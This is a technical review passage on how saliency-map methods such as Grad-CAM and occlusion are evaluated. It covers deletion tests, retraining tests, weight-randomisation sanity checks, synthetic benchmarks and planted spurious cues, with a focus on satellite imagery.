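A deletion test repeats the basic step of occlusion sensitivity many times. Blücher and colleagues observe that the test involves all the same design choices, including the baseline value and the shape of the regions.

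A deletion test can therefore make a mistaken map look correct. In the farmland tile where a black square raised the output, the occlusion map marks the field as evidence against farmland. A deletion test with black squares would give the same result, though the output may have risen because the square was black and not because it hid the field.

Occlusion also has a built-in advantage at the first step. If the test removes the same windows with the same baseline value, no other map can give a better first window, because the occlusion map is made by measuring the drop for every window.

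Occlusion's advantage may not last. In the harbour tile, occlusion gives both identical ships a value of zero. A deletion test that follows the occlusion map may therefore not remove the ships until late, while one that follows a map marking both ships would lower the score after two steps. Deletion tests can thus reveal that occlusion misses redundant cues while hiding the fact that it reacts to the baseline value.

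The 2016 paper that introduced Grad-CAM used occlusion maps as the reference for judging its faithfulness. Across 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM maps had an average rank correlation of 0.254 with occlusion maps, compared with 0.208 for class activation mapping and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The paper concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods.

A correlation of 0.254 is weak evidence for that conclusion. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two methods ranked the parts of a photograph in the same order of importance, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated, so the rankings mostly differed. The margin over guided backpropagation is also small, given how little that method's pictures depend on what the network has learned.

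Later work shows that the ranking of methods can change with the order in which regions are removed and the way the gaps are filled, which a single test would not reveal. Blücher and colleagues compared integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and plain gradients on the same task. Integrated gradients came first when they removed the most relevant regions first and filled the gaps from random training images. It came last when they only reversed the order or only switched to filling the gaps with a diffusion model, and first again when they did both.

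They propose combining the two orders in a single measure, the symmetric relevance gain. In the four-segment example, subtracting the MoRF mean from the LeRF mean gives 0.20 for the correct map and 0 for a random one, however quickly the model loses confidence in general. They report consistent rankings across 40 ways of covering an image. The measure is an improvement and is easy to adopt. But all 40 ways cover part of the image, so an error they all share would not make the rankings disagree.

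*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows the effect of the baseline value on Grad-CAM itself. The study tested a vision transformer on breast scans, removing the most relevant patches first. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, so lower is better.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark value, outside the normal range | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
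| Very bright value, outside the normal range | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Patches excluded from the attention calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's score hardly changes from row to row, but the random order's score does. Grad-CAM's lead therefore grows from 0.008 in the first row, where the map looks useless, to 0.176 in the last, where the same map looks good. The very dark value disrupts the model's predictions whichever patches it replaces, so the test barely distinguishes a map from noise.

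HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in all four rows, but its proof of faithfulness doesn't extend to transformers.

The study also found that methods that use the class have an advantage. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three possible diagnoses, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random order's 0.512. Comparing Grad-CAM directly with a class-independent method such as attention rollout would therefore partly measure the value of knowing the class. The study used only 116 test scans, and its classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time. The exact ranking of methods may not carry over to other models, but the results very likely depend on the baseline value in those models too.

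### Retraining after removal

One way to handle unnatural images is to train the model on them, as a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) does. As Rieger and Hansen describe it, researchers compute maps for the whole training set, set a given percentage of the highest-ranked pixels to the mean, train a new network on the result and measure its accuracy on the test set. They repeat this for several percentages. If the maps found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly.

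*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several methods scored close to random rankings in this test. Rieger and Hansen said the test requires training a ResNet-50 25 times for every explanation method. They estimated that testing all the methods in their study would take 241 days on eight graphics processors, so they left it out.

Retraining also produces a different network from the one the map explains, so the test measures how much information the remaining pixels hold rather than how faithfully the map shows what the original network uses. Suppose a classifier recognises harbours by their ships, and a faithful map marks the ships. With the ships removed, a new network could learn to use the quays and be just as accurate, and the map would score poorly under ROAR. Tahiliani and colleagues found the same problem with spectral bands, where new models trained on the lowest-ranked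 bands did as well as others.

ROAD (remove and debias), a test developed in response to ROAR, addresses the problem that the replacement pixels can themselves leak information. If a map traces every ship exactly, setting those pixels to the mean colour leaves flat, ship-shaped holes, and a retrained network can learn that such a hole means "ship". Its accuracy then stays high, so ROAR penalises the map for being precise. ROAD instead fills each hole with a slightly noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the outline hard to see, and does not retrain the network.

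This should work well for a ship on open water, where the blend is water. In the middle of a forest, the blend looks much like forest, so this fix for the leak has the same weakness as blurs and inpainting.

### Maps trained to pass the test

If the area under the curve measures faithfulness, a direct way to get a faithful map is to search for the pixel ranking with the best area. Møller and colleagues do this with Ra-NEM. They attach a second network to a trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and train the second network to produce maps. At each training step, they keep the k highest-ranked pixels of an image, with k chosen at random, and fill the rest with zeros, a blur or noise. They then adjust the second network so that the classifier keeps its original prediction with more confidence. The trained network makes a map in about 0.004 seconds.

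They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. The average score, insertion area minus deletion area, was 0.494 for Ra-NEM, 0.422 for RISE and 0.390 for Grad-CAM++. The comparison did not include plain Grad-CAM or sliding-window occlusion. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on the other, VGG-16.

Ra-NEM's high score is good engineering, but it is weaker evidence because the method was trained on the same test, with zeros and blurs used in both training and evaluation. Some pixels may rank highly because blacking them out confuses the classifier, and a method that searches for the best score can easily find them. On a ConvNeXt network, Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.199 when the researchers filled removed pixels with zeros and by 0.063 when they used a blur. The three methods in that check ranked in the same order with both fills, which is somewhat reassuring. Ra-NEM's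 maps also changed, as they should, when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

Møller and colleagues describe a more basic limitation. A single ranking can be best at every step only if the best set of n pixels always lies inside the best set of n + 1, a condition they call arguably unrealistic for many models. Suppose a model scores "bridge" at 0.9 when road and water are both visible, 0 when only one of them is, and 0.3 for a faint shadow alone. The best single region is the shadow, but the best pair is road and water. No ranking can put the shadow first and also have road and water as its top two, so any heatmap of this image must fall short of the best possible score somewhere on the curve, even if it accurately reflects the model.

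### A benchmark on satellite and aerial images

Researchers developed all of these tests on ordinary photographs or medical scans. Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021) published an early study on satellite images, *Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods*. They compared ten methods on the satellite collections BigEarthNet and SEN12MS, and judged occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME the most interpretable and reliable. Klotz and colleagues cite the study as an example of using zero as the baseline value, which is a doubtful choice for many spectral bands.

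Klotz and colleagues tested the metrics used to evaluate explanation maps. They used a ResNet-50 for BigEarthNet and ResNet-18 networks for DeepGlobe and Five Billion Pixels. For 1,024 test images per dataset, they scored maps from Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which passes the difference between the outputs for an image and a baseline image back through the network. Random maps served as a sixth method. They used ten metrics, two from each of five categories.

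The metrics were tested by adding noise to the images or to the model's weights. If the noise is too slight to change the prediction, a good metric should give similar scores and rank the methods in the same order. If the noise does change the prediction, the scores should change too, and the original explanation should score better than the one produced with noise. The reliability score averages how well a metric meets these four requirements, and 1 is ideal.

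| Metric | What it measures | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Largest change in the map after slight noise | 0.79 |
| Average Sensitivity | Average change in the map after slight noise | 0.68 |
| Model parameter randomisation | Change in the map's complexity with random weights | 0.68 |
| Complexity | How evenly the map spreads its values | 0.63 |
| IROF | Fall in output as segments go | 0.60 |
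| Random Logit | Similarity of the maps for two classes | 0.60 |
| Sparseness | How concentrated the map is | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Correlation of map values with drops | 0.56 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | Share of the outline that the brightest pixels fill | 0.52 |
| Top-K Intersection | Share of the brightest pixels inside the outline | 0.51 |

The two faithfulness metrics, IROF and Faithfulness Estimate, tied for fifth place and came eighth, respectively. Both were weakest on the last requirement. On BigEarthNet, Faithfulness Estimate ranked the original explanation above the disrupted one in 28 per cent of comparisons, and IROF did so in only 1 per cent. Klotz and colleagues suspect that redundancy within large classes and out-of-distribution images are to blame. But chance alone would give about 50 per cent, so 1 per cent looks systematic. It could also result from confusion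 over whether high or low IROF scores are better, like that in the printed formula.

They then varied IROF's settings on BigEarthNet:

| Removal order | Replacement | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| LeRF | Mean | 0.75 |
| MoRF | Mean | 0.64 |
| MoRF | Black | 0.61 |
| MoRF | Random values | 0.58 |

Changing the order added 0.11, while filling removed pixels with the mean instead of black added only 0.03. They did not test LeRF with black, so the table can't show whether using the mean matters more in that order.

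The case for LeRF is clearest when a class covers most of a tile. Removing the most relevant pixels first then has little effect for a long time, because similar pixels remain, and a faithful map looks poor. In one farmland example that used a Grad-CAM map, the output was still 0.98 after the top tenth of the pixels had been removed and 0.64 after half. With nine tenths removed, it was 0.31 in this order and 0.72 when the least relevant pixels were removed first, so the map's ranking did carry information that was not visible in the first few steps.

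### What the scores say about the two methods

The next table gives the faithfulness and localisation scores for Grad-CAM, occlusion and random maps. Higher is better throughout.

| Dataset | Map | Faithfulness Estimate | IROF | Top-K Intersection | Relevance Rank Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | Grad-CAM | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| BigEarthNet | Occlusion | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
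| BigEarthNet | Random | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| DeepGlobe | Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| DeepGlobe | Occlusion | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| DeepGlobe | Random | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Five Billion Pixels | Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Five Billion Pixels | Occlusion | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Five Billion Pixels | Random | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

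Averaged over the datasets, occlusion has the best Faithfulness Estimate, at 0.73, with Grad-CAM close behind at 0.71. Grad-CAM scores higher on IROF, at 0.61 compared with 0.58 for occlusion. Any advantage occlusion gets because it removes pixels, as these tests do, is small here. On BigEarthNet, occlusion's IROF of 0.48 was the lowest of the five methods and only a little above the random maps' 0.44. Large windows, redundant land cover and a zero baseline in ten spectral bands could each have contributed to the low score.

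The Faithfulness Estimate values are probably converted scores rather than plain correlations. A random map should have a correlation of about 0 with the measured drops, but the random maps average 0.40. The tables also treat higher as better for metrics such as Average Sensitivity, where lower is better by definition, so the researchers must have converted at least some of the scores. The gap between a method's score and that of the random maps is more informative than the method's score alone.

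On BigEarthNet, Grad-CAM localised classes only slightly better than random maps, scoring 0.50 and 0.43 against 0.47 and 0.42. The chance that a random pixel falls inside a class's outline equals the class's share of the tile, so a random score of 0.47 means that a typical class fills nearly half the tile. That leaves little room for Grad-CAM to do better, especially with a map of 4 by 4 cells. BigEarthNet's outlines also come from an existing land-cover product, while people drew those of the other two datasets by hand. On DeepGlobe, Grad-CAM's Top-K score was 0.15 above random.

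These numbers show that overlap with land-cover outlines hardly distinguishes good maps from noise on Sentinel-2 images, not that Grad-CAM fails on them.

### The recommendation of Grad-CAM

Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general baseline because it is versatile, fast and easy to interpret. It came first in two overall rankings, one that averaged all ten metrics and one that used the most reliable metric from each category. The table below shows the scores for the second ranking, averaged over the three datasets without the researchers' normalisation.

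| Metric | Property | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IROF | Faithfulness | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | Localisation | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Stability | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Complexity | Compactness | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Model parameter randomisation | Response to random weights | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Grad-CAM's lead over occlusion comes mostly from stability, with smaller contributions from its response to random weights and from compactness. The two methods differ by only 0.03 on faithfulness and 0.01 on localisation, so the best method overall in these rankings is not necessarily the most faithful.

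A map can be stable and compact without reflecting the model. For example, a map with the same small bright spot in the middle of every image would be perfectly stable and very compact. The Local Lipschitz Estimate, which measures stability, had the highest reliability of any metric, yet on DeepGlobe random maps scored 0.78 on it and occlusion scored 0.43. Random maps also beat all five methods on Average Sensitivity on two of the datasets, and on Random Logit on all three.

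This can happen because the reliability test checks only whether a metric behaves consistently, and a metric can be consistently wrong. Klotz and colleagues write that "reliability alone does not imply validity" and that the results are indicative.

Two features of the experiment also helped Grad-CAM. First, all the networks were ResNets, in which Grad-CAM at the output of the last block is an exact breakdown of the class score, apart from the negative values it drops. The benchmark gives no reason to expect Grad-CAM to perform as well on VGG-style networks or transformers. Second, the only uninformative baseline was a random map. An edge filter, which did well in Rieger and Hansen's experiments, would have been harder to beat.

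Grad-CAM is much faster than occlusion. On DeepGlobe, a Grad-CAM map took 0.12 seconds, an occlusion map 2.04 and a LIME map 28.63. At those rates, half a million tiles would take about 17 hours with Grad-CAM and 12 days with occlusion, but for the few hundred tiles that most studies examine, the difference is a matter of minutes. Checking a map with IROF took 13.26 seconds per image, over a hundred times as long as making one with Grad-CAM.

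So Grad-CAM is a sensible first choice for a quick look at a ResNet. The benchmark doesn't establish that it is more faithful than occlusion, and it saves only two seconds per map, so there is little reason not to compute both. The advice to test maps using LeRF with mean replacement is better supported, and following it takes no extra computation. However, the main scores came from the software's default settings, so nobody yet knows how the five methods would rank under the recommended ones.

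### Removing unequal areas

A deletion curve compares maps fairly in one respect, because it removes the same number of pixels or segments from the image at each step for every map. Tests that cut the heatmap at a fixed brightness can remove more of the image for one map than for another.

Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, studied a network that outlines buildings in aerial images. They removed every pixel with a map value above 0.4 and measured the share of building pixels the network still found. This share was 93.6 per cent in the original image. It fell by 7.9 percentage points when they used Grad-CAM's map and by 44.5 when they used Score-CAM's. They conclude that Score-CAM is the most effective method.

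They don't report how large the removed areas were, and the procedure doesn't make them equal. Each method spreads its values differently, so a threshold of 0.4 could remove a tenth of the image for one map and half for another. In a second test they kept only the bright areas, and the network found 74.8 per cent of the building pixels with Score-CAM and 54.8 per cent with Grad-CAM. Differences in area could explain the results of both tests, because a map that highlights more of the image would cause a larger drop in performance when its bright area is removed and a smaller one when only that area is kept.

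The pixel counts add up to about 262,000, the number of pixels in one 512 by 512 image, so they describe either a single image or an average over several. The paper doesn't give a spread.

The task also makes the result hard to interpret. Removing a building's pixels makes the building harder to outline, so a map that merely copied the network's predicted outline would do extremely well while adding nothing to the prediction. Removing the same number of pixels for every method, and including the predicted outline and a set of random patches in the comparison, would show how much of the 44.5 points is due to Score-CAM.

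## Tests where the right answer is known

A deletion test has no correct map to compare with, so its result depends on how the researchers remove the pixels. Some tests avoid this problem because researchers know part of the right answer in advance. Researchers can erase what a network has learned and check whether its maps change, or generate images from a formula that gives each pixel's contribution. They can also plant a cue in the training data and check whether the maps highlight it.

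### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A saliency map that stays the same when random numbers replace a network's learned weights can't depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based their weight-randomisation test on this idea. They randomised the output layer and made a new map, then randomised the layer below it as well and made another, continuing down to the first layer. This took 17 steps for an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet. In a second version, they randomised only one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

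They compared each new map with the original by eye and with several measures, including rank correlation and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. Levy Abitbol and Karsai's study of income in French cities used Guided Grad-CAM, so the fine detail in its maps comes from a method that failed this test.

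Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth, and two smooth maps with large dark areas can have a high SSIM even when their peaks differ.

Guided backpropagation fails because it sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that the method partly reconstructs the input image and, under certain conditions, does so even with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues also worked through a tiny network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. In a smooth area the same positions are active everywhere, so every pixel gets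 the same value. At an edge the pattern of active positions changes, so the edge shows up in the gradient whatever the filter's weights are.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input, or approximately do so, have a related problem. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, because the image is one of the factors. The signs of the values had become random, but a map of absolute values doesn't show this. When the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

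The same study trained networks on shuffled labels until they memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. Their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Grad-CAM's maps for these networks changed and became more disconnected, while guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

### What passing the test means

Passing the weight-randomisation test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it is faithful. A program that computed a faithful map and then turned it upside down would pass, because randomising the weights would change its output completely, but it would show the evidence in the wrong place. Grad-CAM passes too, yet on a modified VGG-16 it highlighted a strip of the image that could not affect the output.

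Failing a randomization test is also hard to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that random noise gets nearly the best possible score when SSIM measures the change. Two unrelated noise maps have almost no covariance, so their similarity is close to zero, as it would be if the method had responded strongly to the randomized weights. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as plain gradients.

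Their other objection concerns the order of randomisation. When only the upper layers are random, the network still contains the trained lower layers:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

Here φ is the trained part and g is the random part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave that pixel dark before and after randomisation. In a VGG-16 example, the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant after randomisation. ResNets change even less, because their skip connections carry features around the random layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained correlated with the original ones, and the map correctly stayed largely the same.

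They also found that guided backpropagation clearly beat three gradient methods in a deletion test, despite doing badly with random weights. This is weaker support for guided backpropagation than it looks, because the test replaced patches with a blurred copy of the image. Blurring destroys edges, which guided backpropagation highlights, so an edge filter that doesn't use the network might have done well too.

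The result of such a test also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. They built tasks in which the two should differ. In one, each image contained two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for the two networks, and the trained network's map highlighted the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. A tile filled with forest is more like the single digit than the pair of objects, so it is a poor image for this test.

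*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports a more limited version of the original finding. Every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation produced different maps when the model's weights were randomized.

### The revised test and its results on satellite images

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages the maps over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so a noisy method loses its advantage. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

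q = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

H is the entropy of the map's histogram, which is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values spread evenly over their range. For example, a trained network's map with 85 per cent of its pixels in one of four brightness bins and 5 per cent in each of the others has an entropy of 0.59. If the random network's map fills the four bins equally, its entropy is 1.39 and q is 1.36.

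The histogram ignores position, which is a serious weakness. If randomising the weights moves a bright spot from one corner of the tile to the opposite corner, the histograms before and after are identical and q is zero, even though the map now highlights a different part of the tile.

The maps from all ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, changed to some degree, so all ten methods pass a test of only whether the map depends on the weights. All scored poorly in absolute terms, and no method was consistently best. In some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a random map. The repairs made the test more reliable in most settings, though often only slightly. On a ResNet-18, the entropy version was slightly less reliable than the original test for both sets of methods that included Grad-CAM (0.65 against 0.67, and 0.63 against 0.64,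 where 1 is ideal).

Klotz and colleagues used the entropy version on their three satellite datasets, and included occlusion:

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| DeepGlobe | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Five Billion Pixels | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Grad-CAM scored well above random maps on all three datasets, while occlusion scored slightly below them on DeepGlobe. An occlusion map still depends on the weights whenever the network's outputs do, because each value in the map is a difference between two outputs. The low scores more likely reflect the entropy measure. Large overlapping windows produce a smooth map with few distinct values for any network, trained or random, so the entropy can rise only a little.

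### Images made from a formula

With synthetic data, researchers can know the contribution of each pixel instead of only knowing that a map should change. Mamalakis and Ebert-Uphoff (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a climate-like prediction problem from additively separable functions, in which the target is a sum with one term for each input:

F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

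They trained a fully connected network to learn F and compared its maps with the known terms.

Even when the model's formula is known, each input's contribution depends on the baseline value it is measured from. If F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and both inputs equal 1, the contributions are 3 and −2 from a baseline of 0, 6 and −4 from a baseline of −1, and both zero from a baseline of 1. A saliency map can therefore match the answer for one baseline and contradict the answer for another.

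In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) drew circles and squares on images of 65 by 65 pixels and trained a convolutional network to decide which kind of shape covered more area. They used 450,000 images for training, and the network classified slightly more than 99 per cent of 50,000 new ones correctly. With a blank image as the baseline, a correct explanation of the answer "circles" should give every pixel in a circle a positive value, every pixel in a square a negative value, and the background zero.

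The table gives approximate correlations between the maps and this answer for the example images.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, composite rule | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| The same with a flat rule in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Input multiplied by gradient | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Deep SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values | 0.5 to 0.6 |
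| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, positive signals only | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The lowest-scoring method found every shape and produced clean maps. It scored badly because it gave the circles and squares the same sign, so its maps showed which shapes mattered but not which answer each shape supported.

Mamalakis and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion, but some of the results are predictable. Grad-CAM drops negative values, so it could mark at most the shapes that favour the chosen answer. Their network also ends in three fully connected layers, and in such networks Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients can distort the map.

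Occlusion would have an unfair advantage on the 2021 benchmark. When the target is a sum, replacing input i with a baseline value b changes the sum by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(b), which is exactly the known contribution. Covering one input at a time would therefore score perfectly on any network that had learned F perfectly. The benchmark can't reveal occlusion's main weakness, because a sum contains no redundant cues like the two identical ships in the harbour tile.

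In a further experiment, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel of the circle-and-square images and adjusted the first layer so that the network's predictions did not change. Pixels inside a shape were now 0 and background pixels were −1. Several methods that had done well now assigned zero to the inside of every shape, because they multiply by the input. Integrated gradients did the same when the baseline stayed at 0. A change of units, such as from kelvins to degrees Celsius, can have this effect in real data.

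The shift would not change the Grad-CAM map, since everything after the first layer's adjustment is unchanged. Occlusion with a baseline of 0 would give a badly wrong map, because a window of zeros that erased part of a shape before the shift would now leave the shape unchanged and add a square to the background. The correct baseline is then −1, which is easy to overlook when a program standardises the bands automatically.

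These benchmarks also give the correct answer only for the formula, and even a highly accurate network may reach the same result another way. For example, it could judge the area of a square from its outline. A faithful map of that network would be bright only along the edges, and it would correlate poorly with an answer that marks the whole square as important. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the network only approximates the formula, and they used a large training set to keep the difference small.

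They then applied the methods to a real task, counting atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in climate simulations. The methods produced very different maps, and the gradient-based ones were too noisy to interpret, probably in part because the network was deeper. Experts had outlined the rivers, but the researchers didn't treat the outlines as the correct answer because the network may use information from outside them.

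### Cues planted in the training data

A planted cue is closer to the problem researchers face. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and calculated

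spurious score = (images that switch to the cue's class) / (images tested)

The researchers classified a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for every cue and class were below 0.1. They therefore knew the correct answer from this direct test before they looked at any map.

The table shows the SSIM between maps for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. In the first two rows, the reference is an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

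| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant network, tag present, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tag present, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent, tag-reliant network against normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the picture, all four methods highlighted it if the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably if the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). Further tests are therefore needed to show whether a network uses a tag that the map highlights.

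The bottom row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and only looks at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem. The numbers alone support this less firmly, because a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the two networks' maps did differ for three of the methods. But maps can differ between two training runs of the same design even without a spurious cue, and a user normally has no clean network for comparison. Reporting the similarity between two normal networks trained separately would have helped.

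A network's reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect. None of the methods reliably showed it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Reliance on haze, season or the sensor's calibration may be similarly hard to detect in satellite images, since these affect the whole tile and leave no particular area for a heatmap to highlight.

In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. For a network that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation, whether or not participants had been warned about such cues. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures reliance on concepts the user names in advance, rejected the network, with a median rating of 2.

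This study tested neither Grad-CAM nor occlusion, so their false alarm rates may differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal cues nobody suspects. Still, the practical advice from Adebayo and colleagues is sound for any heatmap. To confirm a suspected cue, a researcher should compute the map on images that contain the cue, for the class that the cue predicts.

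In satellite and street-level work, saliency maps often raise suspicions that remain untested. The Finnish peat fields marked as protected suggested that the naturalness network relies on wetland, which could be tested by replacing the wetland in the images. The camera car in the Amsterdam heatmaps is a similar case. The photographs of Tokyo and Pittsburgh were taken at different camera angles, a cue that a heatmap would probably never reveal because an angle has no location in the picture.

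Some researchers take a dark area on the map as evidence that the classifier doesn't use that part of the image. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) report 99.52 per cent accuracy on photographs of crop diseases, and take Grad-CAM maps as evidence that the predictions rest on diseased leaf tissue and not on the background. Swapping the backgrounds between classes would test this claim. Radar images of vehicles need a similar check if each type of vehicle appears on its own patch of ground. If a network can still identify the vehicle when a rectangle of fixed size covers it in every image, the network must be using the surrounding ground.

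### Where the evidence is and what it consists of

A heatmap doesn't show which property of a highlighted location the network uses. Suppose a network recognises rooftop solar panels in aerial photographs, and its map is bright on a panel. The network might be responding to the dark blue colour, the grid of fine lines or the rectangular outline, and the map could look the same in all three cases. If the network relies on the blue colour, it will probably miss black panels.

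Suppressing one property at a time can distinguish these cases. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Edit to the bright area | Property it mainly removes | Score for "solar panel" |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.0 |
| Convert it to grey | Colour | 4.7 |
| Cut it into squares and shuffle them | Outline | 4.5 |
| Blur it lightly | Fine texture | 1.1 |

These results would suggest that the network depends mostly on texture. But each edit has side effects. Shuffling creates new edges, and blurring softens the outline as well as the grid. Applying the same edits to an equal area of bare roof shows how much the score changes from the editing alone. Colour and texture may also be redundant, like the two ships in the harbour, so removing both together is a useful test too.

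For a satellite image with ten bands, where converting to grey makes little sense, a better edit gives every pixel in the area the same ratios between bands as the surrounding roof while keeping the pixel's overall brightness. This removes the spectral difference between panel and roof but keeps the texture.

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) divides the evidence by scale, using wavelets to split an image into coarse and fine detail. This suits overhead images, where a scale in pixels corresponds to a length on the ground. At 10 centimetres per pixel, for example, detail four pixels wide is 40 centimetres across, which could separate the lines on a panel from its outline. In a weight-randomisation test on a ResNet-18, the maps correlated less with the originals as more of the network's layers were randomised. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they assign the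 evidence to the right scale.

### How to check one suspected cue

Suppose the solar panel network's heatmaps are often bright on swimming pools. Houses with pools may be more likely to have panels, so a pool would be a useful spurious cue. The following checks use new tiles, chosen without looking at their heatmaps. The numbers are again invented.

1. **Remove the cue.** Take 200 tiles that contain a pool, replace the pool with lawn from the same tile, and record the change in the class score. Repeat with a second kind of fill, such as paving, in case the network reacts to the lawn.
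2. **Compare with equal-sized regions.** In the same tiles, cover a random part of the garden with the same shape and fill. Cover other garden objects too, such as sheds and trampolines, as a harder comparison.
3. **Paste the cue into other images.** Add a pool to 200 tiles that have no pool or panels and that the network classifies correctly. Count how many switch to "solar panels". Paste sheds of the same size into the same tiles to measure the effect of pasting itself.
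4. **Retrain without the cue.** Choose training tiles so that pools are equally common with and without panels, train several new networks, and repeat the pasting test.

| Check | Measurement | Pool | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing | Average fall in score | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Pasting | Tiles that switch, out of 200 | 62 | 8 |
| Pasting after retraining | Tiles that switch, out of 200 | 10 | 7 |

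The original network uses pools, but not for every tile. Its spurious score is 62/200, or 0.31, between the limits that Adebayo and colleagues set for normal and cue-reliant networks. The comparison column matters because eight tiles switch when the researcher pastes in a shed.

If removing pools lowers the score but pasting them in has no effect, the network may respond to a pool only alongside something else, such as a large house. If pasting pools in raises the score but removing them doesn't lower it, the original tiles probably contain enough other evidence, including the panels, to keep the score high. Tiles with a pool and no panels are therefore especially useful in the first check.

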